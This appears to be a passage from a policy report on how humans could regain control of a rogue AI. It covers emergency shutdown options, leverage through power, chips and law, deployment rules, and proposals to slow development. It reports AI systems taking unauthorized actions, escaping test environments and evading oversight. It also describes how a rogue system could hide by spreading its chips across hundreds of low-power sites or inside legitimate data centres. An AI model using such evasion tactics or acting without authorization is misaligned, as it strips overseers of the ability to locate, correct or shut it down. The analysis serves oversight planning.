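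Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered what would be left if early containment failed and a hostile system had spread around the world. He assessed three last resorts:

- **An electromagnetic pulse.** Nuclear explosions high above the Earth could damage electronics over huge areas. They would also disable power grids and hospitals, might miss protected equipment, and could lead another country to think it was under attack.
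- **A worldwide internet shutdown.** This would stop copies from communicating, but the internet has no single switch, and many countries and companies would have to act together. Copies already running on a local machine could carry on.
- **Another AI system.** People could release software that hunted the rogue system or used up the computers it needed. They would have to trust the new system and then control that one as well.

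Vermeer found none of these promising, but he started with the worst case, after everything else had failed, so his finding doesn't mean humans would certainly lose. It does mean that people can't rely on pulling the plug once a system has spread. The options that are easy and reliable all have to be used before then.

### Electricity, chips and law

The strongest argument that humans would stay in control is that AI runs on equipment that people own, power and can locate. A leading chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so a group of agents running on 10,000 chips would draw about 14 megawatts, as much as nearly 12,000 American homes. A utility knows which of its customers use that much. Police can enter the building, and the owner can cut the power.

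Control of the chip supply gives people another advantage. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. A few governments could stop new supplies within weeks. A rogue system would still have its existing chips for years, but it couldn't easily grow.

The law also favours people at present. Banks can freeze accounts, courts can order cloud companies to hand over records, and an AI system can't go to court to stop them. In most cases, everyone who has to carry out a government's order against an AI system is human.

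These advantages are large, but each has a weak point. The same 10,000 chips, split into groups of 16, would fill 625 sites that each drew about 22 kilowatts, less than a fast charger for electric cars. These sites would be much harder to find, though the agents would work less efficiently because they could communicate only over ordinary internet connections. Agents inside a legitimate data centre wouldn't need to hide their electricity use, because the company would be paying for it.

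Humans could almost certainly take back control from any AI system that existed in 2026, though doing so might be slow and expensive. People still run the power stations, the chip factories and the police, and AI agents could not yet make a rogue deployment highly robust. Governments can watch for three changes that would shrink this advantage: robots taking over the physical work, powerful models needing far fewer chips, and essential services no longer being able to run without AI.

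### Rules that limit deployment

Few laws restrict where AI can be deployed. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks during 2025, and that most risk management was still voluntary.

| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | People able to oversee, override and stop systems used for safety in electricity, water, traffic and other critical services | Military and national security uses, and systems used only for scientific research |
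| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that sign must assess and reduce the risk of loss of control | Developers that don't sign, who must show in other ways that they obey the Act |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework, assess risks from their own internal use and report serious incidents | Any licence or ban on deployment |
| American policy on autonomous weapons | Appropriate human judgement over the use of force | A human decision on every strike |

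The EU's rules for high-risk AI come closest to ensuring that a system can be shut down, because they require that someone be able to stop it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these rules until as late as December 2027. The rules also can't provide another way to do the system's work, so an operator with a stop button and trained staff may still not dare to use it if a city would lose power.

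California's law requires developers to consider what their own models might do inside the company, including evading oversight. That is the setting that matters most for a takeover. Developers must normally report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens to kill or seriously injure people. Although 15 days is short by regulatory standards, it is a long time when the software involved can copy itself. Companies also can't report an incident until they notice it, which was the slowest step in 2026.

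The way a law defines loss of control determines which incidents it covers. The EU code refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would count any system that behaves contrary to its instructions or beyond the scope its designers intended. Each of Claude's unwanted forms would qualify under the bill. A broad definition gives officials early warnings, but they could miss the serious ones among thousands of trivial reports. Requiring companies to log minor cases and report major ones immediately would avoid much of this.

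Outside checks depend heavily on developers' goodwill. METR's early 2026 assessment let any of the four participating companies withdraw silently before approving the release of its private information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own account of its risks, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. But a company with something to hide could have behaved differently, and a law giving inspectors a right of access would remove that choice.

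### Proposals to slow development

Some proposals would limit how quickly AI becomes more capable, so that monitoring, law and fallback systems have time to catch up. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken small steps in this direction. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), they have paused some training, delayed some releases and offered certain models to selected partners first. They have also signed a joint letter on "Pacing the Frontier", but neither is stopping AI development.

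Many researchers want stronger limits on AI development. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) reports growing calls for a slowdown, though it objects to describing the year's escapes from test environments as AI "going rogue", because the phrase treats software like a person and hides other important problems. In October 2025, a public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe.

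In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which shows what enforcement might involve. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, well below the estimated amount for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 leading chips of that period, and inspectors would monitor the registered clusters.

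Like a shutdown, such a treaty would benefit from the fact that chips are hard to make and large clusters are hard to hide. It would work best if governments acted before efficient models could run on small clusters. But it would stop much useful research, and each government would have to trust that the other wasn't training models in secret. It would also give the inspectors and the states behind them a lot of power over everyone else's technology.

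A slowdown meant to protect human control has to cover AI use inside the developer's own company, which is the most dangerous setting, as well as public releases. If only public releases slowed, a developer could keep a stronger model to itself and use it to build the next one. Outsiders would see a pause while the model's access and permissions inside the company kept growing.

People would also have to use the extra time to prepare. Operators could practise running essential services without AI, and governments could rehearse withdrawing a widely used model with the cloud companies, hospitals and banks that would have to carry out the order. A rehearsal would show which services couldn't cope without the model, while there was still time to fix them.
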